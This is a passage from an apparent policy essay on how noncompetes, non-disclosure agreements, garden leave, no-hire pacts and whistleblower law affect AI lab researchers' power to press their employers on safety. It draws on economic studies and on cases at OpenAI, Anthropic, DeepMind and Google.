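The looped transformer is a difficult example because Anthropic's staff would have to tell OpenAI's staff what their company was building. Companies guard model designs especially closely. Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access" excludes model architectures, and OpenAI dismissed Balesni, Korbak and Wang during an inquiry into a leak about an architecture. Organisers could settle for a promise not to work on such designs, but then neither company's staff could check whether the other's were keeping it.

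Employees also cannot object to plans they do not know about. Google signed its Pentagon contract quietly. Wiblin complains that Anthropic circulated its draft federal bill in private, making it hard for insiders or outsiders to oppose. After the text leaked, critics attacked it online, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part limiting state laws. A staff organisation with a right to information might have objected sooner, though executives who expect trouble from staff also have more reason to withhold plans from them.

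An employee organisation might not want caution either. Its members would include people with large shareholdings in a company about to go public, and people who joined to build the most capable models. Meta's petitioners, for example, wanted privacy. Safety researchers have started most of the organising at the frontier labs, but the labs depend most on the staff who train the models, and an organisation that needed their support would have to take up their priorities. The two groups probably agree most easily on the automation of their own jobs, as Alexander suggests.

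People in Washington complain instead that researchers make the labs unreliable partners. Officials told Curi that companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another, and a source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer led on policy. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A government negotiating with a lab may reasonably wonder whether the lab's executives can deliver what they promise. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner, and the administration had its own reason to resent staff who wanted more rules, because it wanted fewer.

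Alexander argues nearly the opposite, that organised staff would make a lab's promises easier to believe because someone inside could investigate and protest if executives broke them. Both arguments can be right, depending on the promise. Staff make it harder for a company to commit to something they dislike, such as unrestricted military use, or to abandon something they want, such as admitting outside evaluators. A government that wants a lab to slow down would benefit from staff who would strike if the lab sped up again. The Pentagon wanted the freedom to use models as it chose, and it could turn to other suppliers when one lab's staff or leaders resisted.

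## What studies of other industries show

Nobody seems to have run a controlled study of staff pressure at AI labs, but economists have tested parts of the argument in other industries. They have asked whether workers who can move more easily get more from their employers, whether people complain more when losing a job would hurt them less, whether outsiders learn more when secrecy agreements weaken, and whether employers then behave better.

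Most of these studies use changes in American state law and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed where the law changed with how they changed over the same period for similar workers or firms elsewhere. The difference measures the law's effect only if outcomes in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

### Noncompetes and bargaining power

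Noncompetes are common well beyond executives. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) surveyed 11,505 people in the American labour force for *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* and estimated that about 18% had a noncompete at the time and 38% had agreed to one at some point. Only 10% of people with noncompetes negotiated over them, and about a third first saw them after accepting the job. The rate was highest in engineering and computing jobs, at about 30%, according to the Institute for Social Research's *Prescott and colleagues find incidence of noncompetes in U.S. labor force varies*.

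The 18% figure is partly a guess. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023) explain in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* that 15% of people in the survey said they had a noncompete and another 30% did not know. Other surveys have produced figures from 11% to 47%. A survey also cannot show how noncompetes affect people, because the firms that use them differ from other firms in many ways. The survey's most relevant finding for the labs is that noncompetes are common even in states whose courts will not enforce them. Workers who do not know the law may obey a void clause, just as most people leaving OpenAI signed exit agreements because of a threat that the company would probably have struggled to carry out.

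From July 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes only for employees of businesses that earn most of their income from software and information technology. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses official employment records from 2013 to early 2017 to compare these workers with other workers in Hawaii and with technology workers elsewhere. Before the ban, about 9% of the technology workers left their employer each quarter. The ban raised that rate by almost one percentage point, an increase of about 11%. Monthly pay rose by 4.2% for new hires, but average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7%. New hires would be expected to gain most because the ban applied only to new contracts.

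New hires in Hawaii earned about 5.5% more in the first year after the ban on noncompetes but only about 1.7% more in the following nine months, partly because pay in the state's other industries caught up. Because Hawaii is small and isolated, the economists also followed technology workers' careers from 1991 to 2008 in the 30 other states whose records they could use. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, a technology worker had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than a comparable worker in a state that did not enforce noncompetes. But states that enforce noncompetes may treat their technology workers worse for other reasons, which weakens this comparison.

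Hawaii's ban also covered agreements not to recruit former co-workers. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (2023), such agreements make it harder for employees to bring colleagues into a new venture. Nobody can tell how much of the effect in Hawaii came from this part of the ban, but it may matter more at AI labs than at ordinary software firms. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, and several of Ruoming Pang's team followed him from Apple to Meta. A researcher's threat to quit is weaker if they cannot invite colleagues along, because the lab then risks losing only one person.

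The broadest evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues, who scored how readily each state enforced noncompetes in every year from 1991 to 2014 and found 73 changes in the law. Judges made over 90% of these changes while settling disputes between individual employers and workers, so economic trends in the state are unlikely to have caused them. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of strictness reduced the average worker's earnings by about 2%. They calculate that making noncompetes unenforceable nationwide would raise average earnings by between 3.5% and 13.7%, though this extrapolates well beyond the changes they observed.

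Johnson and colleagues also tested why pay falls where noncompetes are easier to enforce. Workers usually benefit when employers compete for staff, even if they stay put, because they can use outside offers to bargain. The study found this only in states where noncompetes were hard to enforce. In strict states, workers' pay still depended on the job market at the time they were hired. Meta's offers led OpenAI to rework its pay in 2025. Judging by these results, the same bidding would have helped researchers with enforceable noncompetes much less.

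Noncompetes can also weaken the bargaining power of people who never signed one. Johnson and colleagues found that a change in one state's noncompete law affected the pay and job moves of workers just across the border. *Mobility Constraint Externalities* reports that where noncompetes are common and enforceable, even workers without one get fewer job offers, move less and earn less. The paper suggests that noncompetes make recruiting slower and riskier for every employer and discourage people from founding companies. If one or two large labs adopted enforceable noncompetes, researchers at the others might therefore have fewer places to move to.

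Results for highly paid people are less consistent. Johnson and colleagues cite one study in which executives' pay fell when noncompetes became easier to enforce, and another, based on more changes in the law, in which their pay rose. Physicians also earn more in states that enforce noncompetes more strictly. People with lawyers and several job offers may be able to negotiate higher pay in return for signing. Frontier researchers are more like them than like the average software worker, so a noncompete might not lower their pay.

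A noncompete could weaken researchers' threat to quit even if it didn't lower their pay. Suppose a lab paid a researcher $3 million to accept a one-year noncompete. The researcher would keep the money whether they stayed or left, but leaving would now mean a year away from frontier work, and the lab would lose less to rivals if they left. A study that looked only at pay would show no harm to the researcher.

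None of these studies measures whether an employer changed a decision that affected outsiders. A law that raises wages by a few per cent might not affect model releases, since a researcher can win a raise alone but needs many colleagues to delay a release.

### When losing a job costs less

Dismissal is one of the harshest ways to punish an employee for complaining. Unemployment insurance, which American states pay to people who lose their jobs, makes it less harsh. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in this benefit, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in firms where poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring suggested that retaliation was more likely.

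The extra complaints led to more violations being found and more penalties. This should not have happened if they were false complaints by weak employees trying to shield themselves from dismissal, as opponents of whistleblower protection worry. An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, also rules out higher benefits as a cause of more misconduct. It estimates that a law that fully protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This figure is an extrapolation, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a wage, and it may be quite inaccurate.

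Unemployment insurance generally pays people who have been laid off or dismissed, not people who resign. Higher benefits therefore reduce the risk of complaining more than the cost of quitting, so the study does not quite test whether people speak up more when they can leave more easily. Its result fits Rusbult's finding that employees with good alternatives speak up more, but it does not settle whether Hirschman was right that people who can leave easily will not bother to complain.

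A frontier researcher with a salary of $300,000 and $1 million of unvested shares would barely notice a larger weekly benefit. Researchers probably rely on savings instead, so a tender offer may make them more willing to annoy an executive. Junior staff without savings and people whose visas are tied to their employer have more in common with the workers who filed the complaints.

Workplace safety complaints mostly concern dangers to the people who make them and their colleagues. A researcher who objects to the release of an AI model is trying to protect strangers as well, and gets only a tiny share of the benefit if the objection succeeds. Fraud against the government is a closer parallel, because taxpayers bear the loss. The US False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower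 programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied appeals-court decisions that increased the financial incentive to sue. With the stronger incentive, more people filed lawsuits, regulators investigated for longer, and the government joined a larger share of the cases.

People will therefore report harm to outsiders more often if the law pays them to. A researcher who believes a lawful release is dangerous can expect no comparable reward. The study also reveals little about people who would report without a reward, and most of the researchers who have resigned from labs in protest appear to be such people.

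Evidence linking noncompetes themselves to misconduct is harder to find. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, mention one study of noncompetes and insider trading and another of noncompetes and earnings management, in which managers adjust the accounts to make results look better. Both subjects are very different from a dispute over a safety test. Executives may manipulate profits to protect their careers, while researchers who object to a release often risk theirs.

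### Secrecy agreements and what outsiders learn

Holstead and colleagues cite estimates that 57% of American employees have a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and only 22% have a noncompete. They count promises not to criticise the employer as NDAs, as do most economists who study these agreements. In a collection of contracts that became public through trade-secret lawsuits, 97% covered everything the employer considered confidential, and 40% made no exception even for public information or an employee's general skills. Almost all the contracts lasted forever. The wide scope of OpenAI's exit agreement was therefore fairly ordinary, unlike its threat to take vested equity.

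NDAs can also silence people who are worried about harm to outsiders. Jeffrey Wigand, a research executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, had to sign NDAs as a condition of his job. After the company fired him in 1992, he tried to tell the public about the health risks of cigarettes. Holstead and colleagues recount that the company successfully sued to stop him from disclosing anything about his time there, and that an interview he had filmed for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* did not run as planned. Wigand is a closer match for a worried AI researcher than almost anyone in the statistical studies, though his is only one case.

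The MeToo movement drew attention to NDAs that hid sexual harassment, and three states responded by limiting them. Laws in California and New Jersey took effect in 2019 and one in Illinois in 2020. California's law is the broadest. It covers all unlawful acts in the workplace and applies to agreements that people had already signed, while New Jersey's covers only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. All three states continued to protect trade secrets.

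In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) examined what workers then wrote about their employers on Glassdoor, a website for anonymous reviews. Their main analysis covers about 3.65 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021. The three states had also passed other laws against harassment, which may have improved workplaces and so hidden some of the effect. To allow for this, the economists compared industries where NDAs are common, such as finance, with industries where they are rarer, such as construction. They then compared how that gap changed in the three states with how it changed in other states.

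The journal PNAS published the study in 2026 with slightly larger effects, according to the Upjohn Institute's summary, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). The institute employs one of the three economists.

| What changed in the reviews | 2022 draft | 2026 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the employer | down about 5% | down about 6% |
| Mentions of harassment | up 22% | up 24% |
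| Length of the "cons" section | up 8% | up about 8% |
| Advice to management | up 3% | up 6% |

The length of the "pros" section did not change, which suggests that people were revealing more bad news rather than just writing more. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title. They had good reason to hide these details before, because more than 100 employers had sued Glassdoor to identify reviewers, though most of these lawsuits failed.

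Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs rather than to the laws themselves. They also found that the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein temporarily lowered ratings before any of the laws passed. They measured short-run effects, and because they could not see which reviewers had signed an NDA, they estimated NDA use for 15 broad industries.

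Ratings for career opportunities and senior management also fell, although the laws protected only statements about unlawful conduct. Workers may have felt freer to criticise in general without checking what the law allowed. If AI researchers reacted the same way, a narrow law such as California's SB 53 might encourage more criticism than it protects. But researchers with millions of dollars in shares are more likely to ask a lawyer first, and a careful lawyer would tell them how little the law covers.

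Holstead and colleagues compared press coverage of firms headquartered in the three states with coverage of firms in other states from 2018 to 2021. Coverage increased after the laws took effect, and the extra articles were mostly negative and about matters such as lawsuits, crime and social responsibility. Financial news did not change, as expected if the laws were responsible, because they did not free employees to discuss trade secrets. Articles citing employees or anonymous sources became more common, and share prices reacted more strongly to negative articles, so investors were probably learning something new. The economists could not observe every conversation between employees and reporters, and the pandemic may have affected coverage differently in these states.

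The increase came from firms with many employees and firms that the press already covered heavily. Frontier labs get enough coverage, but Holstead and colleagues suggest that large workforces matter because companies find it harder to identify who talked, and perhaps only a few dozen people at a lab know a new model's design details. In September 2026, OpenAI's search for the source of a leak soon reached a small group of researchers. The study is therefore a better guide to complaints about a lab's culture, which thousands of employees could make, than to warnings about a particular model.

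California's STAND Act restricts secrecy in settlements of harassment and assault claims. A 2026 policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession reports that the act did not cause the dramatic harm to survivors that some critics had predicted. Those consulted for the brief broadly agreed that settlement amounts had not dropped. Survivors who had accepted silence under the old rules described isolation, fear of enforcement and difficulty finding work. A researcher who cannot explain why they left a lab might have similar but milder difficulty finding work.

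### Whether employers behave better

Complaints may rise because people feel safer complaining or because their employer has become worse, so a rise doesn't prove that conduct has improved. Injuries are easier to interpret. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that after states limited NDAs, workplace safety and other conditions improved and firms filled vacancies more quickly. Staff turnover also fell, according to deHaan and colleagues' presentation of the results. The paper is an early draft, so its findings may change.

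The fall in turnover fits Hirschman's argument that people who expect to be heard are slower to leave. A lab that let its critics speak freely might therefore keep more of them. Fewer resignations at such a lab would not show that its researchers had lost influence.

Protection against dismissal can also improve safety. American employers can generally dismiss workers for almost any reason, but starting in the 1970s some states made exceptions. Safety improved where workers gained protection, although statutes against retaliatory dismissal helped only when the penalties for breaking them were strong enough. Federal safety officials still receive thousands of complaints about retaliation each year.

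Penalties that deter a factory owner might not deter a lab. In the model of forty objectors, releasing early was worth $500 million, so a $1 million fine for dismissing an objector would be 0.2% of the gain. The lab would probably worry more about other researchers quitting in response, and a law against such dismissals would most help staff who could not count on their colleagues to quit.

Fear of the immigration authorities can deter workers from complaining, the opposite effect to legal protection. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* concludes that this deterrence makes workplaces less safe. Researchers on H-1B visas have legal status and far better prospects than most workers in dangerous jobs, but they can still lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job. A lab that employs many of them may therefore receive fewer warnings.

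These findings don't establish that freer researchers would make AI safer. Factory workers rarely ask for a more dangerous machine, so injuries usually fall when employers listen to them. At a lab, the same protection would also help researchers who want a faster release. Safety officials also have rules to enforce when a worker reports an unguarded machine, but they may have none to apply when a researcher reports that a lawful release is rushed.

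Employers can also respond to freer speech by changing whom they hire. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) studied venture-backed start-ups between 2014 and 2022 and found that NDA reforms reduced their hiring of women by about 8%. The fall was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated firms, probably because those firms saw a greater risk of legal claims. The study also found that affected firms promoted more women and lost more male managers, but received less venture funding.

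A lab that feared public criticism could likewise hire fewer researchers who worry about AI risk, whose opinions are often easy to find online. It would then face fewer objections without silencing or dismissing anyone, and a study of complaints might wrongly suggest that the lab had improved. Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates about losing everything for safety's sake. A lab could even ask the same question and hire the people who said they would be furious.

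## What limits on changing employer would do to the check

A frontier researcher in California can usually resign one week and start at a rival the next. A researcher in the same job in London may have to wait up to a year, and some researchers in China reportedly need official permission to travel abroad. These rules affect the check because a threat to quit depends on researchers being able to work elsewhere, and on the lab fearing what a rival would gain by hiring them.

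### The law in the United States

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops a person from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". According to Armstrong Teasdale's *California Noncompete, Nonsolicitation Ban Impacts Businesses Outside State*, the state's courts have applied it to noncompetes and to promises not to recruit former colleagues. The law makes an exception for the sale of a business, so a founder who sells a start-up to a lab could face a noncompete even in California.

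In September 2023 California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 699* (LegiScan, 2023), which extended the state's ban on noncompetes by making them unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*). A companion law, AB 1076, dealt with people who did not know that their noncompetes were void. The National Law Review reported, when AB 1076 was still a bill, that it would require employers to notify current and former staff in writing.

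Senate Bill 699 should help a researcher who leaves Google DeepMind in London for a lab in San Francisco. But an English court might order them to honour the contract, and someone with a home or family in Britain could hardly ignore the order.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, adopted a nationwide ban on almost all noncompetes in 2024. The ban never took effect, because a judge in Texas found that the commission had probably exceeded its authority, according to Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025). On 5 September 2025 the commission voted 3–1 to withdraw its appeals, and it now pursues individual employers instead, as Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025) explains.

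State law therefore still decides whether a lab can enforce noncompetes. The British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), which compares the rules in several countries, lists North Dakota and Oklahoma alongside California as states with bans. At that time Washington State banned noncompetes only for employees earning less than about $123,000. That threshold is too low to protect frontier researchers, since base salaries at OpenAI usually started at $300,000 in 2023. A lab that wanted to hold its American researchers to noncompetes would have to employ them outside California, and it might still be unable to enforce the agreements against anyone who moved to a Californian rival.

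### The law in Britain and China

British courts enforce a noncompete only if the employer can show that it is reasonable. The law sets no maximum length or pay threshold, and employers need not pay people while the restriction lasts, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation* (2026). The Department for Business and Trade estimates that about 5 million employees have a noncompete, typically lasting around six months. It worries that people obey even clauses that a court would reject, partly because the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs.

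In 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using noncompete clauses for some of its British staff. People working on projects such as the Gemini models often face six-month noncompetes, and senior researchers may face a year, according to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*. Some receive full pay during that time. Google replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used noncompetes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests".

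The British government intends to change the law on noncompetes. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation he called the "Bosman ruling for the innovation sector", after the 1995 judgment that let footballers change clubs without a transfer fee once their contracts ended, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026). The Budget later that month confirmed that the reform would cover the whole economy. It did not say whether the government would choose a ban, a maximum length, a pay threshold or compulsory pay, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026). Withers expects the government to publish a detailed position in early 2027, according to its *UK Autumn 2026 Budget* (2026). Governments also consulted on noncompetes in 2016 and 2020, but neither consultation produced a law, according to Mondaq's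 *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority supports banning non-compete clauses for people paid below a threshold and limiting the clauses' length for people paid above it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). Frontier researchers would earn more than any likely threshold, so only the limit on length would help them. A three-month limit, which an earlier government promised in 2023, would cut the longest waits at DeepMind from twelve months to three.

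China restricts travel rather than changes of employer. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify this (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). DeepSeek's staff had earlier begun to surrender their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Rules in force since 1 July also restrict companies from "dispatching technical personnel across borders", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

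None of these measures stops a DeepSeek researcher from joining ByteDance, so Chinese labs can still lose people to one another. But their leaders have less reason to fear losing staff to American labs, and researchers would find it harder to criticise a Chinese lab from the safety of another country.

### Noncompetes

The effect of a noncompete on a lone researcher who resigns in protest depends on where they want to go next. Jacob Coxon left frontier work altogether, so a noncompete would have made little difference to him. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month, May 2024. Under a one-year clause he would have had to wait until May 2025, and rivals may not want to wait that long. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* quotes a former DeepMind employee who told Business Insider, "Who wants to sign you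 for starting in a year? That's forever in AI." A noncompete therefore encourages people who object to their lab either to stay or to leave the field, and in the model of the forty objectors, someone who leaves the field harms the lab less than someone who joins a rival.

A noncompete does less to protect a lab that might lose most of its staff at once, because the lab would lose their work wherever they went, and suing 700 people would not bring them back. But noncompetes would make such a threat harder to organise. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could point to jobs waiting for them at Microsoft. If they had been subject to enforceable noncompetes, the board could have asked a court to bar the few dozen researchers Microsoft needed most from joining it, and the rest might have wondered whether the new team would succeed without them.

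Noncompetes also stop people from founding a competitor. Under such a clause, Anthropic's founders might have had to spend a year outside the field while OpenAI carried on, and investors could have lost interest. Noncompetes do not prevent every new company. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. His company uses reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, instead of building on large language models. That difference may have made it easier to argue that he was not competing with Gemini.

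A noncompete can discourage criticism even though it doesn't forbid it. An employer can choose not to enforce the clause, and one that uses noncompetes "selectively" has to decide whom to release. A researcher hoping for an early release therefore has a reason to stay polite. The reports on DeepMind do not accuse Google of punishing critics in this way, but a researcher can't be sure in advance that it won't. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it adopted its ban, argued that noncompetes chill speech and make it harder to organise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule*.

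### Paid leave before a move

Garden leave is the British name for a period in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll but does not work. It costs the researcher less than an unpaid noncompete, but how much less depends on whether the pay includes shares. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, shares made up about two-thirds of what the company spent on staff in 2025. A researcher on garden leave would lose almost nothing if their shares kept vesting, but most of their income if they received only a salary.

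Paid garden leave makes it easier for a researcher to resign alone on principle, because it provides months of income while they decide what to do next. It also delays public protest. People on garden leave are still employees and owe their employer loyalty as well as secrecy, so the company could dismiss them and stop their pay if they criticised a coming release. By the time they were free to speak, the model would have been in use for months and newspapers would probably have lost interest.

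Labs would find it expensive to use paid garden leave against a mass threat. At the OpenAI subsidiary's average of about £2.3 million a person, keeping 100 people idle for a year would cost £230 million. A lab would do better to pay only the five or ten people whose departure would help a rival most, who are also the people whose support the others need, and let the others leave. Garden leave also delays anyone who plans to found a company, because they can't openly recruit colleagues or set up a competing business while still employed.

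British employers are already using notice periods in this way. Some lengthened them after the government proposed its three-month limit on noncompetes in 2023, according to Mondaq. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to rely more on garden leave if the new law bans noncompetes. The founders of several technology start-ups seem to expect the same, because they recently wrote to the government to complain about notice periods and garden leave as well as noncompetes. This would be an odd result for the check, because a restriction that keeps staff quiet would replace one that leaves them free to speak once they have left.

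### Agreements between labs not to hire

Unlike a noncompete, which the researcher signs, a no-hire pact is made between employers, and their staff may never learn of it. Such pacts are usually illegal. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also treats recruitment and pay as subject to competition law.

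Labs could probably agree openly not to hire one another's researchers only if a government exempted them from these laws, which is more likely than it sounds. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic feared that antitrust law would prevent them from agreeing to slow down together. A loosely worded exemption for safety agreements might also cover no-hire pacts, and executives could defend those pacts as a way to keep dangerous techniques from spreading.

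A no-hire pact would weaken a mass threat the most, because it could keep the whole staff from being hired by any rival, without the labs having to pay anything. If Microsoft had promised not to hire from OpenAI, Nadella would have had to break that promise to make his offer, and he might well have done so. Each lab gains by cheating when a star researcher becomes available, so these pacts tend to be fragile unless someone enforces them.

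Someone leaving alone for a university would not be affected by the pact. Someone applying to a rival would be rejected without knowing whether the pact or their own record was the reason. This uncertainty could also make researchers more careful about what they say in public, since labs could easily use the same promises to blacklist critics. New companies, however, would not be parties to the pact and could hire from every lab. A pact might therefore encourage people to found new labs, which its members would be unlikely to want.

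### Equity lost on joining a rival

Under OpenAI's old leaving agreement, people who criticised the company risked losing their vested equity. A lab could instead cancel the equity of people who join a competitor. The Department for Business and Trade expects some employers to withdraw deferred pay in this way if the government bans noncompetes. California courts would probably treat the loss of vested shares as a restraint under section 16600, but labs elsewhere might be freer to do this.

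A forfeiture rule takes money from the researcher rather than time, and a rival can repay the money. Meta could easily repay $10 million to someone it badly wanted, but would be less likely to do so for an ordinary researcher. Even a mass threat to quit could remain credible if a wealthy company was willing to hire everyone. If each of the 747 people who signed the OpenAI letter had stood to lose $1 million, Microsoft could have compensated them all for about $750 million, far less than it had already pledged to OpenAI.

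Founders would be worse off, since a new company has little cash and could offer only its own shares in exchange. Anyone who resigned in protest and went to a university or a charity would keep everything. The rule would therefore make leaving the field cheaper than joining a more careful lab, and encourage objectors to go where their departure hurts the old lab least.

The rule's effect on critics would depend largely on who decides what counts as a rival. It is hard to say whether a non-profit that tests models or a start-up that sells safety tools competes with the labs. If the lab can decide this after someone has left, a critic with vested shares has good reason to keep quiet, even though the rule would not forbid them to speak.

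### Whether the check would survive

There is a case that restrictions would remove the check. In the model, a noncompete means that researchers lose more by leaving and the lab is harmed less. Staff would also come to depend on one employer for their income and for access to the computers they need. By the time someone returned after a year away, AI systems might have taken over part of their job.

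Researchers could still leave the field, since no noncompete can prevent that. Leaving is also becoming easier to afford. Staff who sold shares in a tender offer may be able to live for years without a salary, so they could sit out a year's noncompete or retire. Restrictions would affect junior researchers most, because they have less saved. But a wealthy researcher who retired quietly would put little pressure on the lab, so the threat would depend on researchers being free to explain their decision in public, as Coxon did.

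Making it harder for people to leave may also make them complain more. In Gehlbach's model, members who cannot easily leave gain more by organising. DeepMind's British staff are a rough test of this. Some of them have noncompetes that Californian law would void, and the staff voted to unionise in May 2026.

In October Google researchers protested against a clause in some of their contracts that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, told the BBC about the clause. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit for similar reasons, published its wording. Dozens of colleagues then discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji that read "1984", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag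 They Say Could Silence Criticism*. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, and a few days later the company said it had removed the lifelong part from new contracts. It has not said whether it will amend existing ones.

This fits the idea that people who cannot easily leave will protest, but doesn't prove it, because the Pentagon contract gave these staff a strong reason to organise and British law may have made it easier for them to form a union. The results also fit the less encouraging half of Gehlbach's argument, that leaders can concede less to people who are unlikely to leave. Google lost nothing by giving up a clause it probably could not have enforced in full, and it had already gone ahead with the Pentagon contract that the staff most wanted it to refuse.

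The remaining argument against worrying about restrictions is that free movement mainly speeds up development. Governments want to reform noncompetes because they think people who can move freely will start more companies and spread ideas faster. The Department for Business and Trade cites FTC estimates that a nationwide American ban would create 8,500 more new businesses a year and raise the number of patents by 20% to 34% a year, although research spending might fall by up to 8.1%. These estimates cover the whole economy and may not hold for a handful of labs. But someone who fears a race to build powerful AI could reasonably see more new labs and faster-spreading techniques as drawbacks.

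Restrictions would also help a lab whose leaders wanted to slow down. If such a lab stopped training larger models, some of its researchers would want to leave for a rival that hadn't stopped. With a one-year noncompete, the lab could pause for several months without losing them or their knowledge to its competitors. Restrictions make leaders less dependent on their staff, whether the staff want more caution or less, so the harm restrictions do depends on how careful the leaders already are.

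Most of the pressure for speed does not come from staff. If every researcher had to stay put, investors, customers and competitors would still want faster progress, but researchers who wanted caution would have lost their main way of getting it. A lab's leaders also have less need of a threat from staff to do what they already want. Restrictions on changing employer therefore seem more likely to weaken pressure for caution than pressure for speed, unless the leaders are already looking for a reason to slow down. This is a judgement about incentives, and nobody has measured the effect at a frontier lab.

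Free movement can also weaken the check. The Department for Business and Trade expects some employers to respond to a ban on noncompetes by sharing less information within the company. A lab that can't stop people from leaving has good reason to limit what each of them knows. Researchers who see only their own part of a project will find it harder to notice a dangerous plan or argue against it.

### Rules that might keep the check

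A government could allow some restrictions but limit the damage to the check, for example by requiring employers to give full pay for as long as a restriction lasts. France, Germany and Italy already make employers compensate people for the period of a noncompete. Burnham complained that British workers were "held back and unpaid", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026) says this may be a sign that Britain will follow them, though an earlier government rejected the idea in 2023. Compulsory pay would discourage labs from imposing restrictions on everyone, since each one would cost money. It would also let researchers resign without losing their income during the restriction.

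But compulsory pay would not restore much leverage, because a lab would willingly spend a few million dollars to keep its best researchers away from rivals. A lab could abuse the rule by paying only salaries, so the law would have to cover shares that would have vested. The law would also have to let people speak as freely during the paid period as if they had left, or the lab would be buying several months of silence. Researchers could abuse the rule too, for example by resigning just before a planned retirement to collect a year's pay. A lab could prevent this by releasing people from the restriction if their move would not harm it, but they would then know that their threat to quit had little force.

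A short maximum length would be simpler, but the Department for Business and Trade points out that workers and businesses would be unlikely to go to court over a clause of one to three months. Workers might therefore obey such a clause even when it was unreasonable. Employers might also come to treat the maximum as the normal length.

Another option, which the British working paper doesn't include, is to exempt people who leave over safety. Such an exemption would have let someone in Leike's position join a more careful lab at once, but it would be easy to abuse. A researcher with a large offer from a rival could write an alarming memo and then resign, and a court would struggle to tell this person from a sincere objector. A rule could require the researcher to have raised the problem internally before receiving the offer, and an independent panel could decide disputes. Labs could still drag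 out these cases until the researcher's knowledge was out of date.

Another problem with the exemption is that researchers worried about safety could leave, while those who wanted faster progress would have to wait out their noncompetes. The least careful labs would then lose their critics first, as Hirschman predicted.

A rule based on where people go would be easier to apply, because nobody would need to examine their motives. It could bar labs from enforcing noncompetes against anyone who joins a university, a government body or a non-profit that tests AI models. The old lab could not easily abuse such a rule, but a rival might, by setting up a nominal non-profit to house new recruits for a year. Regulators could prevent most of this by refusing the exemption to organisations that a lab controls or mainly funds. The exemption would not make departures more damaging to the old lab, but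 it would help outsiders find people who understood its models and could judge its claims about them.

Protecting public criticism would do the most to preserve the effect of a resignation, because it lets the person say what was wrong. Britain already protects some criticism. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any part of a worker's contract that would prevent a protected disclosure, which means reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger that the worker reasonably believes to be in the public interest to reveal. Dangers to health and safety count, but a general complaint that a lab is moving too fast or doing too much military work probably would not.

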